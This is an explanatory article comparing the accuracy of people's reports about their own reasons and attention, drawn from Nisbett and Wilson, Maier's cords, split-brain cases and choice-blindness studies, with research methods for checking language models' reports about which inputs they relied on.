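# Human errors in reporting reasons and attention as a standard for judging machine self-reports

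## What is a report about one's own reasons or attention, and how can it be checked?

A self-report is what a person or an AI model says about its own states or processes. For example, a woman might say she chose a flat for its kitchen, or a language model (a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece) might summarise a file and add that it relied mainly on the third paragraph. Either statement can be wrong without anyone intending to deceive, even though both sound like plain descriptions of what just happened.

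Psychologists have been checking people's reports about their own reasons and attention for about half a century. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot say accurately what influenced their judgements. Researchers now run similar checks on language models and find many inaccurate reports too. Someone who faults a machine for an imperfect account of its reasons may be faulting it for something people also do, so it helps to know how accurate people are before deciding how accurate a machine should be.

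### What would make the two statements true

The most direct way to check a model's statement that the third paragraph influenced its summary most is to delete that paragraph, run the summary again and see how much it changes, then do the same with each of the other paragraphs. If deleting the third paragraph changes the summary most, the statement was about right. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) writes this change as a distance, d(M(x), M(x∖x̃)), where M(x) is the model's output on the full input x, M(x∖x̃) is its output with the piece x̃ removed, and d is a measure of difference suited to the task. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) includes several versions that need less computation or are more elaborate. One deletes many different combinations of passages and fits a simple statistical model to the results.

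The woman's statement is harder to check, because nobody can rerun her decision with a worse kitchen in the flat. A researcher can instead show her many invented flats that differ in kitchen, rent, size and light, record which ones she picks, and work out how strongly each feature affects her choices, which is called its attribute weight. If the kitchen has the largest weight, her statement fits the way she chooses in general. It could still be false of this flat, which she may have taken because she was tired of looking.

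Both procedures give an outside estimate of what information affected a response, which can be called measured information use. An investigator gets this estimate by changing the information or by fitting a model to many responses. The estimate can be wrong. If the sixth paragraph of the file repeats the third, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so a test that deletes one paragraph at a time will rate both as unimportant. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats this as a structural fault of methods that score each passage by its separate contribution.

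Something similar happens when the model has already learned the paragraph's content in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a documentation page stating that a certain command works in an older version of a programming library. The page supports the model's answer, but a model that learned the fact in training gives the same answer without the page. They therefore ask whether a passage is necessary (the answer fails without it) and whether it is sufficient (the answer survives on that passage alone). The two measures can differ widely. In one of their tests on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, the single passage that an attribution method ranked highest recovered 46% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Deleting it reduced the gain by only 6%, presumably because the other passages could substitute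 for it.

The report "I relied mainly on the third paragraph" is ambiguous. It might mean that the summary would have come out differently without the paragraph, or that the paragraph alone would have been enough to produce the same summary. A checker has to decide which claim to test before calling the report wrong.

### Cause, weight, gaze and attention

The woman could have said several other things about the kitchen, and each would need its own check. "I took the flat because of the kitchen" gives the cause of one response. "The kitchen matters to me about twice as much as the rent" gives weights, which can be estimated only from many choices. "I looked longest at the kitchen photographs" is about her eyes, and an eye tracker can check it by recording fixations, the short pauses of the eyes on one spot. "I was concentrating on the kitchen" is about attention, the information her mind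 was busy with, which no instrument measures directly.

Where people look, what they attend to and what affects their choices often go together, but they can differ, so evidence about one can mislead about another. People can attend to something at the edge of their vision without moving their eyes. Someone choosing a flat can stare at a picture of the bathroom while thinking about the rent. She might study the kitchen for a minute because it is odd and then decide on price. Something she never thought about, such as the order in which she saw the flats, may also change which one she chooses.

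A focus report is a self-report of which parts of the available information the reporter attended to or relied on. The model's remark about the third paragraph is an example. A language model summarising text has no gaze to track. Engineers use the word "attention" for a calculation inside the model that sets how much the processing of each word draws on the other words, but a word can score highly in that calculation and make little difference to the answer. A deletion test can therefore check only the claims about cause and weight in a model's focus report.

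### Confabulation

A confident explanation with no basis is usually called confabulation, which began as a medical term. In the late nineteenth century, the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described patients with what he called "illusions of memory". Murray and Finocchiaro recount in *These Confabulations Are Guaranteed to Improve Your Marriage!* that one of these patients, who plainly could not move about, said she had been out for a walk. In 1901, Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous, dream-like confabulations from "confabulation of embarrassment", which covers a gap in memory; the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces the distinction to him.

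Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes Henry, a patient with damage to the front of his brain, whose answers show how the gap-filling works. Henry said he had been married for four months, but he had been married for thirty years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he said they were adopted. They were his biological children, and he believed what he was saying.

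Psychologists and philosophers later extended the word "confabulation" to cover healthy people explaining ordinary choices, such as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, who tended to pick the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and then said they chose it for its quality. Many definitions no longer require the claim to be false. Murray and Finocchiaro argue that when a patient with Capgras delusion claims that an impostor has replaced a relative, the claim would be a confabulation even if it happened to be true, because the patient has no evidence for it.

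Murray and Finocchiaro set out the philosopher William Hirstein's definition of confabulation, which has six conditions. The person makes a claim, believes it and is confident of it; the thought behind it is ill-grounded; the person does not know this; and the person should know it. Murray and Finocchiaro object that the last condition makes confabulation a malfunction by definition, and Bortolotti holds that people explaining everyday choices are not typically in a position to recognise their own ignorance. Without that condition, a confabulation is a sincere but ill-grounded explanation, given without awareness that it is ill-grounded, and this definition fits both Korsakoff's patients and the shoppers.

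A liar knows that the story is untrue or unsupported, so lying is something else. Honest error takes more care to separate, and Bortolotti does it with three imaginary shoppers who all say that they chose the brightest of the identical pairs of stockings:

- Sylvia really does believe that the right-hand pair is the brightest, and she picks it for that reason. She is wrong about the stockings and right about herself.
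- Roberto picks the pair because of its position and then cites its brightness. He confabulates.
- Swati also picks by position, but she hears "why?" as a request for a good reason to choose that pair, and supplies one. She was never trying to describe the cause.

An experimenter who hears only their answers cannot tell the three apart. People can also have good evidence for a mistaken report about themselves. If the flat-hunter's notes from the viewing rank the kitchen first, she has evidence when she repeats that the kitchen mattered most, even if she actually chose the flat for its low rent.

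The word "confabulation" is hard to apply to language models because most of Hirstein's conditions for it concern belief, knowledge or confidence, and researchers have no agreed test for those in a model. A deletion test can show that a model's explanation is wrong but not whether it was sincere, so "inaccurate" is usually the safer description.

### Accuracy and privileged access

Suppose the woman is right that the kitchen decided her choice. She may have noticed this as she made up her mind, or she may have inferred it from the flat's splendid kitchen and the fact that people like splendid kitchens. A friend who had seen the same advertisements could have made the same inference. Nisbett and Wilson thought that even correct reports about such judgements come from this kind of inference, in which people apply shared theories about what usually causes what, and sometimes the theory happens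 to fit.

Any self-report therefore needs two tests. The first measures its accuracy, or how well it agrees with an outside measure such as measured information use. The second compares that accuracy with an observer baseline, which is how accurately an outsider with the same visible evidence describes the same process. If the woman and her friend each name the decisive feature correctly in 70 of 100 choices, her reports are fairly accurate but no more accurate than her friend's.

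A self-report would suggest introspection only if the reporter had an advantage over an outside observer. Introspection here means learning about one's own mental process by a route that the observer does not have. Philosophers call this route privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains it with the example of hunger. A person knows that she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by her face, her words or a physiological measurement.

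*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an accurate self-report made without privileged access. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person reads it and correctly reports a fever. The fever did cause the report, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too.

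Reports by language models can follow the same pattern. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment in which models had to classify how strongly their stored knowledge resisted contradictory text in the prompt, such as a suggestion that the capital of France is Rome. This task is close to a focus report because it concerns whether a model relies on the text or on its memory. On one version, Llama 3 70B chose the correct category out of three 46% of the time, and the original researchers took such success as a sign of introspection. Singh and colleagues then gave a simple classifier only the model's initial encodings of the two names, "France" and "Rome", taken before the network had processed them in context. The classifier scored 50%. For a second model, Gemma 3 27B, the model scored 48% and the classifier 57%. The models may have introspected in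 some way, but the task did not require introspection to reach these scores.

How well a self-report compares with an observer's guess depends on who the observer is. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with randomly drawn weights on five attributes. The models' stated weights then correlated with the weights driving their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, while guesses by the same models without that training correlated at 0.10 and −0.01. Knowing what people usually like could not help with random weights, so the trained models clearly beat an observer who had only common sense. But an observer allowed to collect the models' choices could work out the weights, which is how the experimenters measured them. Song and colleagues set a stricter standard, requiring the report to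 come from a process more reliable than any an outsider could run with the same or less computation.

Some models predict their own behaviour better than another model trained to predict it. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to predict how its answer to a multiple-choice question would change depending on whether a planted hint was present. It described the outcome exactly right in 83.4% of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B, a different model of similar size, reached 58.1% after training on the same task about Qwen. Researchers disagree about what this advantage shows. Singh and colleagues reply that a model has a head start because it already uses its own internal code, which an outsider must first learn, and that this head start need not involve any monitoring of its own thinking. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the wider evidence similarly. It accepts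 that models model themselves better than other models do, but denies that this shows explicit awareness of their own processing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) concludes that it is often hard to establish introspection from accurate behaviour alone, and looks for evidence in the model's internal mechanism. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the results on privileged access mixed.

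The dispute doesn't need to be settled for many practical purposes. A reader who wants to know which paragraph to double-check needs the report to be accurate and has little reason to care how the model arrived at it. Privileged access matters when the report is supposed to reveal something that outsiders could not find out as easily.

### Keeping score

A single accuracy figure can hide the direction of a report's errors. Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested ten models that handle both images and text. In one task they gave a model either a film's poster or its plot summary and asked for the film's genres. They also asked whether this evidence was sufficient and what the answer would be with the other item added, and then they added it. In the median test setting the answer changed for 70.1% of films, while the median rate of predicted change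 was below 10%. Models seldom called their evidence insufficient, but they were often right when they did. Part of the gap came from a remark in the question that repeating the current answer was normal. Removing that remark for two of the models raised the median rate of predicted change on the film task from 10.3% to 32.0%, but across the reworded tests actual change still mostly exceeded predicted change.

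The illustrations below use a model that summarises 100 files of five paragraphs each and reports what it relied on.

| Term | Meaning | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | The information affected the response and the report omits it | The third paragraph mattered in 40 files and the report names it in 24 of them, so it misses 16 (40%) |
| False report | The report names information that had no measurable effect | The report names the third paragraph in 30 files, and in 6 of those (20%) deleting it changed nothing |
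| Correlation (r) | How closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, from −1 to 1 | Stated weights of 1, 2 and 3 against measured weights of 2, 4 and 6 give r = 1 |
| Chance level | The score that guessing would earn | Picking the most influential of five paragraphs at random succeeds 20% of the time |
| Ceiling | The best score that the measurement allows | If the deletion test itself picks the wrong paragraph in 20% of files, a perfect report agrees with it in only 80% |
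| Normalised score | (observed − chance) ÷ (ceiling − chance) | An observed score of 50% gives (50 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.5 |

Misses and false reports need to be counted together, because a report that lists every paragraph has no misses even if most of them didn't matter. Each rate also needs to be compared with its own chance level. The third paragraph mattered in 40 of the 100 files, so a model that named it at random would be right 40% of the time, and the 80% in the table is a real improvement on chance. Javadov and colleagues use a similar baseline to judge their models' claims of insufficient evidence.

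Correlation ignores scale, as the row of weights shows. Someone can rank every feature correctly and still misjudge how much each one counts. Noise in the outside measure also keeps the expected correlation below 1, even for a perfect report. If two repeats of the measurement correlate at 0.64, a perfect report can be expected to correlate with either one at only 0.8, the square root of 0.64.

The normalised score puts different tests on one scale. Trinh and colleagues' figure of 46% has the same form, with accuracy without any context as the floor and accuracy with the full context as the ceiling. Chance is 25% for a person choosing among four options and 50% for a model answering yes or no, so their raw percentages are not directly comparable. Normalising corrects for that, but it requires knowing the ceiling. If the ceiling were 100% instead of 80%, the 50% in the last row of the table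 would give a normalised score of 0.375.

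## Do people know what influenced their judgements?

Nisbett and Wilson made three claims in their 1977 article. The first is that people often cannot say accurately how a particular stimulus, such as a word or another person's presence, affected a judgement or choice. Sometimes they do not know that the stimulus was there, or that their response has changed. The second is that people explain their responses by judging how plausible it is that such a stimulus would cause such a response, rather than by consulting a memory of the process. The third is that correct reports also come from this judgement of plausibility.

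Examples of error can support the first claim, but testing the third requires an observer baseline.

### Maier's two cords

The best-known of the older experiments in the article comes from Maier's *Reasoning in Humans* (1931). Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a large room full of poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords, and asked 61 students, one at a time, to tie the two hanging cords together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. Three solutions were fairly obvious, such as lengthening a cord or pulling it in with a pole. Maier was interested in a fourth, which was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum.

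Twenty-four students found the pendulum solution unaided. When the others had run out of ideas, usually after ten minutes or more, Maier walked to the window and set one cord swinging slightly as he passed. If that failed, he handed the student a pair of pliers and said that they were enough to solve the problem. Another 23 students then found the solution, on average 42 seconds after the hint that worked, and 14 never did.

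Maier asked the 23 where the idea had come from. Only seven of them (30%) credited the swaying cord, even after follow-up questions. Eleven others said that he had been near the cord and had perhaps moved it, but that they had paid no attention.

Maier also gave a small group two hints, first twirling a weight on a string and then, several minutes later, swaying the cord. The three people who solved the problem did so after the sway, but all credited the twirling. Nisbett and Wilson call the twirling a useless hint and conclude that even the students who correctly credited the sway may have been guessing. Three people are weak evidence for that. Maier said only that the sway was far more efficient than the twirl, judging "from limited data".

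Maier's results also contain a pattern that Nisbett and Wilson leave out. Seven of the 23 students reached the pendulum solution in two steps, wanting the cord to swing before they thought of adding a weight, and six of those seven credited the sway. The other 16 thought of the whole solution at once, and only one of them credited the sway. Maier thought the first group remembered the swinging cord as a separate stage because they had spent time thinking about it. He thought the sudden arrival of the whole solution kept the others from being aware of what had prompted it.

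### Influences that people missed

Nisbett and Wilson thought the existing evidence was too patchy to settle the question, so they ran a series of small studies. In one, 81 male psychology students memorised a list of word pairs, some chosen to bring a particular word to mind later. For example, learning "ocean–moon" was expected to make students more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight of these pairs made their target words more common, on average doubling their frequency from 10% to 20%.

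When the experimenters asked the students to explain their answers, the students almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could recall almost the whole list. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. When the experimenters asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students said the words had probably affected their answers.

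The stockings study began as a failed attempt to influence shoppers with smell. Fifty-two people judged which of four identical pairs was the best quality, and they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. In a companion study with 378 people and four different nightgowns, people also preferred those on the right. No one in either study mentioned position as a reason. When asked directly, almost everyone denied that position had mattered, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson accept that some people may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

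In another study, people seem to have got the direction of influence backwards. Students watched an interview with a college teacher who spoke English with a European accent. Half saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both films, yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. His manner had evidently affected these ratings. The students denied that their liking for him had affected them, and those who saw the cold version said instead that these three traits had made them like him less.

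### Influences that people wrongly reported

Nisbett and Wilson also found that people reported influences the experimenters could not detect. They gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the extract without its description of the baby's messy crib, some without its description of the baby, and some without either. Removing either passage changed the average emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who had read the crib passage said it had increased the impact.

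An average can stay the same while individual ratings change, so the level average alone doesn't show that the 86% were wrong. But if each of their ratings had risen by one point, the ratings of the remaining 14% would have had to drop by about six points, the entire length of the scale. Most of the 86% were therefore probably wrong if they meant a sizeable effect. They could have been right about a very small one, and a story about a drowned baby may already be rated so high on a seven-point scale that a messy crib could add little.

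In a similar study, 90 students watched a documentary about poverty. Some of them heard a power saw in the corridor, some watched with the projector out of focus, and the rest had no distraction. Neither disturbance lowered the ratings of the film, but 55% of the students who heard the saw said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those with the blurred picture said the same, which Nisbett and Wilson describe as the one case of reasonably good accuracy they found. The experimenter had just apologised for the poor conditions, which may have led students to think they ought to have been affected.

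### What a group difference can show

In the word-pair study, Nisbett and Wilson tried to measure awareness with an "awareness ratio", the number of people who reported an influence divided by the estimated number whom it influenced. The ratio ranged from 0% to 244% across the eight target words.

Suppose, for example, that 100 students learn "ocean–moon" and 100 do not. If 20 of the first group and 10 of the second answer "Tide", the pair influenced an estimated 20 − 10 = 10 students. If five of the 20 say the pair affected them, the awareness ratio is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%.

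The figure of ten influenced students comes from a subtraction, so we can't tell which students they were. The five who said yes may all be among them, or they may all be people who would have said "Tide" anyway. We therefore can't conclude that half of the influenced students knew about the influence. The table gives the number of the 20 students whose answers could be correct.

| Students who say the pair affected them | Awareness ratio | Most who could be right | Fewest who could be right |
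|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 50% | 15 | 5 |
| 10 | 100% | 20 | 0 |
| 20 | 200% | 10 | 10 |

A ratio of 100% is compatible with every student being right and with every student being wrong. Ratios far from 100% are more informative. At 200%, at least ten students must have reported an influence that was not there, and at 0% ten must have missed one, though we still can't tell which ten. Even these conclusions assume that the pair never steered anybody away from "Tide".

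In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, Smith and Miller (1978) object, among other things, that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies people access to it. In the word-pair study, for example, the "cause" is a difference between two groups, but each student belongs to one group and never learns what the other group answered. A student who says that her mother uses Tide may also be naming a real cause, since the word pair might have had no effect on someone who barely knew the brand. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their stimuli may often have been necessary but not sufficient for the response, so people may often have been right that something else mattered more.

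Nihm (1984), in *Self-reports on mental processes*, offers a mock recipe for proving that people lack self-insight. The experimenter deceives participants, shows each of them only one version of the experiment, and then asks them to identify what was manipulated. Hogarth (2014), in *Automatic processes, emotions, and the causal field*, raises the related question of whether the relevant set of possible causes is the investigator's or the participant's.

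These objections make it hard to say how many individuals were wrong, but they do less to justify the firm denials. Shoppers who could not know whether position affected them could have said so, and hardly any did. Since the preference was almost four to one, some of the denials must have been false.

### The stockings reconsidered

Newell and Shanks develop Smith and Miller's more specific objection to the stocking study in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). The shoppers examined the pairs one at a time from left to right, as Wilson and Nisbett confirmed in a fuller report of the study in 1978. If a shopper prefers each new pair unless it is worse than the one before, she will always end up choosing the rightmost of four identical pairs. Position then matters only because it sets the order of comparison, and she is correct when she says that she was judging quality.

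Newell and Shanks compare the shopper to someone who views flats on Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her choice. They argue that to show an unconscious influence on the shoppers, the experimenters would have had to ask about this kind of step-by-step comparison and hear people deny it, but the experimenters did not ask about it.

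*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, argues that researchers using the study have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and confused introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it. On this reading, a shopper might know how she was deciding without knowing what made her decide that way.

The comparison rule is a guess, though Nisbett and Wilson similarly suggested that people had carried over the habit of "shopping around" before settling on anything. If the guess is right, the shoppers may have described their thinking accurately. But they were still wrong to say that position made no difference, because many of them would presumably have chosen a different pair if the same pairs had been laid out in another order.

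The study is also limited as a test of self-knowledge because the four pairs of stockings were identical. Nobody had a good reason to prefer one pair, so any explanation that cited better quality was bound to be wrong. People may explain their choices more accurately when they have a good reason for them.

### Accurate reports and the observer's guess

The main evidence for the third claim, that even correct reports come from shared theories, is an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five details: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated how likeable,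 sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each detail had affected each rating. A separate group of observers never saw the file and answered only general questions, such as how much more they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

Nisbett and Wilson report the following correlations.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the measured effects | Readers' reports and the observers' guesses |
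|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Both the readers and the observers were very accurate about intelligence, and the observers' guesses correlated with the measured effects at 0.98. Both groups did badly on the other three ratings. Nisbett and Wilson had predicted this. Everyone learns that good grades are a sign of intelligence, so both groups could get the answer from common knowledge. It is much less obvious that people give kinder ratings to someone they expect to meet. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people's accuracy about what influenced them is no evidence of awareness unless they are more accurate than observers.

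The principle is sound, but the correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares only five pairs of averages, one for each detail in the file. With five pairs, two unrelated sets of numbers will produce a correlation stronger than 0.5, positive or negative, about 40% of the time. The readers could easily have a fair amount of self-knowledge despite their correlation of 0.14 for sympathy.

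Averaging people's reports can also hide what they know about themselves. Suppose one reader cared mostly about looks and another about grades, and both said so. The average report would not show this self-knowledge and would resemble what people in general believe. Each reader saw only one version of the file, so the experiment could not measure what had swayed her in particular or check it against her report.

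Smith and Miller reanalysed the data and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their mental processes. They also said that several studies by Nisbett and his associates used inappropriate statistical tests, and that the group stated its overall position in a way that no evidence could refute. They recommended that researchers ask under what conditions people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they have it. Newell and Shanks cite later experiments in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could.

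### How far the evidence generalises

Nisbett and Wilson wrote that they chose situations largely because they expected people to be wrong about what influenced them, so their studies cannot show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also reported that their attempt to pick such situations mostly failed. Most of the stimuli they expected to have an effect had none, and many they expected to have no effect had one, so their predictions were no more accurate than their participants' reports. Their selection still favoured odd influences, such as the position of a garment on a table, over the ordinary reasons people have for most of what they do.

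Nisbett and Wilson also drew much of their case from other researchers' experiments on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of having acted against one's own opinion. In a typical experiment, people write an essay against their real view. In theory, those who feel they chose freely to write it shift their view towards the essay, while those who were made to write it do not. When asked, participants seldom mentioned any such process. Elliot Aronson, a leading researcher in the field, told Nisbett and Wilson that when he explained his theory to his participants, they usually found it very plausible and thought many others had probably reasoned that way, but said that they themselves had not.

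Nisbett and Wilson anticipated the objection that Aronson's participants might have been right and his theory wrong. They replied that, whatever had gone on in people's minds, something about the manipulated situation had changed their behaviour, and the participants never mentioned it.

That reply depends on the effects being real, and at least one of them is now in doubt. Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated the essay experiment in 39 laboratories with about 4,900 participants, following a plan registered in advance. Participants told they had a free choice ended up with much the same attitudes as those given less choice. If freedom of choice had no effect, participants who didn't mention it weren't overlooking an influence. Writing the essay did shift attitudes compared with writing a neutral one, so participants could still have missed that influence.

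The replication also does not address a finding about memory that Nisbett and Wilson stressed. George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high-school students discuss school busing, a policy for racial integration, with a persuasive confederate who argued against whatever the group believed. Most of the students who had favoured busing opposed it afterwards. When asked to recall their original opinions, and warned that the experimenters would check, the students who had favoured busing remembered, on average, having opposed it all along. The experimenters had recorded the students' earlier answers, so they could identify this error without relying on a theory about hidden causes.

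### Delay and short-term memory

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to explain when people's reports should be accurate. In their model, people can report information that they attended to, because it passes through short-term memory, the small store that holds what someone currently has in mind. Reports are most reliable when people speak while the information is still there, as when they think aloud during a task. If they speak later, they have to retrieve it, and some of it will be gone. If they never attended to the information, they have nothing to retrieve and can only infer an answer.

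Delays before people were questioned could explain some of the errors in Nisbett and Wilson's review. In one experiment by Michael Storms and Nisbett, people with insomnia took a dummy pill that supposedly caused alertness and a racing heart. They reported falling asleep 28% faster than before. The researchers' theory was that participants could now blame the pill for feeling wound up. Interviewed at the end of the experiment, participants instead credited a finished exam or an improving relationship, and insisted that they had forgotten the pill soon after taking it. By then they were trying to remember what they had been thinking on earlier nights.

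Under Ericsson and Simon's model, the shoppers probably didn't report position because they had never attended to it. Delay can't explain the omission, because the interviewer asked for their reasons as soon as they announced a choice. Maier's results also fit the model, since the students who reported a swinging cord were those who had thought about it for a while.

Ericsson and Simon therefore agree with Nisbett and Wilson that people in these experiments were inferring, but disagree about how much this shows. They think the experimenters asked for something that people's memories did not contain, and that a better question would have got a better answer. They give the example of asking people whether they used subgoals to solve a problem. Anyone can say yes, but if a person names particular subgoals, and these suit the problem and match other evidence about how she solved it, her answer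 is hard to explain unless she remembers having them.

Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend The Introspection Controversy*, argues that Nisbett and Wilson overgeneralised from a few kinds of mental process to all of them. He also notes that they allowed that people might report accurately if an experimenter interrupted the process as it happened, told them to watch it closely and coached them beforehand. Hurlburt's own method does all of this. His participants hear a beep at some point in the day and describe what they were experiencing at that moment, without trying to explain why.

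Nisbett and Wilson also made an exception for attention. They included "the focus of his attention at any given point in time", along with current sensations and plans, among the things a person knows better than an observer. They offered no experiment to support this and seem to have thought it obvious. If they are right, a person who says "I was concentrating on the kitchen photographs" is more likely to be correct than one who says "the kitchen photographs decided it". Their doubts apply mainly to the second statement.

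Ericsson and Simon are cautious about people's reports of where they are looking. They say that people often don't attend to this, so someone who has to report it must observe her own behaviour to find out.

### Split-brain patients

In all of these experiments, the outside measure of influence came from groups, but the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga worked with patients in whom he could identify the cause of a single action. Surgeons had cut each patient's corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. After this operation, a picture flashed briefly on the left of a screen reaches only the right hemisphere, and one flashed on the right reaches only the left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people.

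The most famous case is a teenage patient known as P.S., whom Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux described in *The Integrated Mind* (1978). They showed his left hemisphere a chicken claw and his right hemisphere a snow scene, then asked him to point to related pictures from a set that both hemispheres could see. His right hand, controlled by the left hemisphere, chose a chicken. His left hand chose a shovel, which went with the snow. When they asked him why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced this answer, had no information about the snow. It had seen the claw and his left hand pointing at a shovel, and the explanation connected the two.

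In another test, Gazzaniga flashed the instruction "walk" to a patient's right hemisphere. The patient stood up and began to leave. When asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. Gazzaniga called the system behind such answers "the interpreter". He thought it was a normal function of the left hemisphere, which constantly constructs explanations for a person's actions from whatever information is available to it.

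P.S. gave an accurate explanation and a confabulation in one answer. He did choose the chicken because of the claw, but his remark about the shovel was a plausible theory about why someone might want one, much like the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson attribute to their participants. In his case, though, it is hard to argue that the experimenter had picked the wrong cause or that someone else in the group made the error.

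It is less clear how far these cases apply to people with intact brains. Few patients have taken such tests, and all had severe epilepsy before surgery. The operation also created the gap in P.S.'s knowledge. With an intact corpus callosum, information about the snow would have reached his speaking hemisphere, and he would probably have said that the shovel was for the snow. The cases show that a human brain can produce a fluent explanation without information about the real cause and without the speaker noticing anything missing, but they cannot establish how often the causes of a healthy person's choices are unavailable in the same way. Researchers have since found a way to detect individual errors in people with intact brains, by secretly handing them an option they rejected and asking why they chose it.

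## Do people notice when they are asked to explain a choice they did not make?

People usually do not notice, at least when the experimenter switches their choice by sleight of hand. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Most participants noticed nothing and gave a reason. Johansson and colleagues called this failure "choice blindness".

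The experimenter knows which face each participant pointed to, so the trick can expose an individual's error. If someone pointed to a blonde woman but says they chose the face for its dark hair, their explanation of that choice is wrong.

### The card trick

The trick has four steps:

1. The experimenter holds up two photographs. Behind each one is a hidden card showing the other face.
2. The participant looks at them for two seconds, five seconds or as long as they like, depending on their group, and points to one.
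3. The experimenter lays the pictures face down and slides the hidden card across the table, while the sleeve of the moving arm covers the original photograph.
4. The participant picks up the card, about two seconds after last seeing a face, and explains the choice.

The swaps came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs. Participants also explained three choices that the experimenter had not swapped, so the researchers could compare the two sets of explanations.

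Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at once, counting any sign that something seemed wrong. Including swaps they claimed in later interviews to have noticed raises the figure to at most 26%. These figures cover 118 participants and exclude two who saw how the trick worked because the experimenter fumbled it.

That second figure is generous. The interviewer first asked whether anything had seemed odd, then asked more specific questions and finally revealed the trick. Participants who then said they had noticed something like it looked through their chosen pictures and picked out the suspicious ones. The researchers counted correct picks even when the participant had also picked out genuine choices. Some of these participants may have been suspicious earlier without saying so, while others may have become suspicious only after hearing about the trick. If the researchers had used only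 the opening question, they would have added one detection.

Participants with unlimited time noticed more, but even those who also had the less similar faces noticed no more than 27% of swaps immediately. Among people who had missed every swap, 84% said they would have noticed a swap.

### Explanations for real and swapped choices

Some explanations fitted only the picture the participant was holding. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* describes a man who said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none. Other explanations fitted only the original picture, as when a participant holding a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her because she smiled. That participant was apparently giving a real reason for the original choice without noticing that the face had changed. A remark such as "she has a nice face" would fit either picture.

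Johansson and colleagues had raters code the explanations without telling them which ones followed a swap. After a swap, people were no more likely to have nothing to say. Their explanations were about as long, contained about as much laughter and used the past tense about as often. The raters also found them equally emotional, detailed and certain. People questioned their own motives more often after a swap, but in only 5% of those explanations.

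Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, looked for subtler differences in explanations from another 80 people. They compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 that followed an unnoticed swap. Some participants answered briefly, while the experimenter encouraged others to talk for up to a minute. The researchers counted hedges such as "I suppose", pauses, nouns, adjectives and pronouns, and measured how complex the language was.

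Only two of more than 30 measures differed between explanations of real and swapped choices, and only in the longer answers. Nouns made up 8.9% of the words when people explained real choices and 7.8% after a swap, while positive adjectives made up 4.7% and 3.7%. Chance alone would produce a couple of such differences among so many comparisons, and neither appeared in the 2005 explanations. The same measures revealed more than twenty differences between men's and women's explanations, so they were not too crude to find anything.

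Johansson and colleagues claimed only that people may sometimes confabulate when they explain some decisions. The psychologists James Moore and Patrick Haggard, commenting on the 2006 results, went further. They thought the similarity between people's explanations of choices they had made and choices they had not made implied that both might come from the same process. Johansson and colleagues called this a hypothesis still to test.

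Their caution is justified, because true and false statements can sound the same. "I liked her eyes" has the same number of nouns and hedges whether or not her eyes determined the choice. The comparison shows that wording is a poor guide to whether an explanation is genuine.

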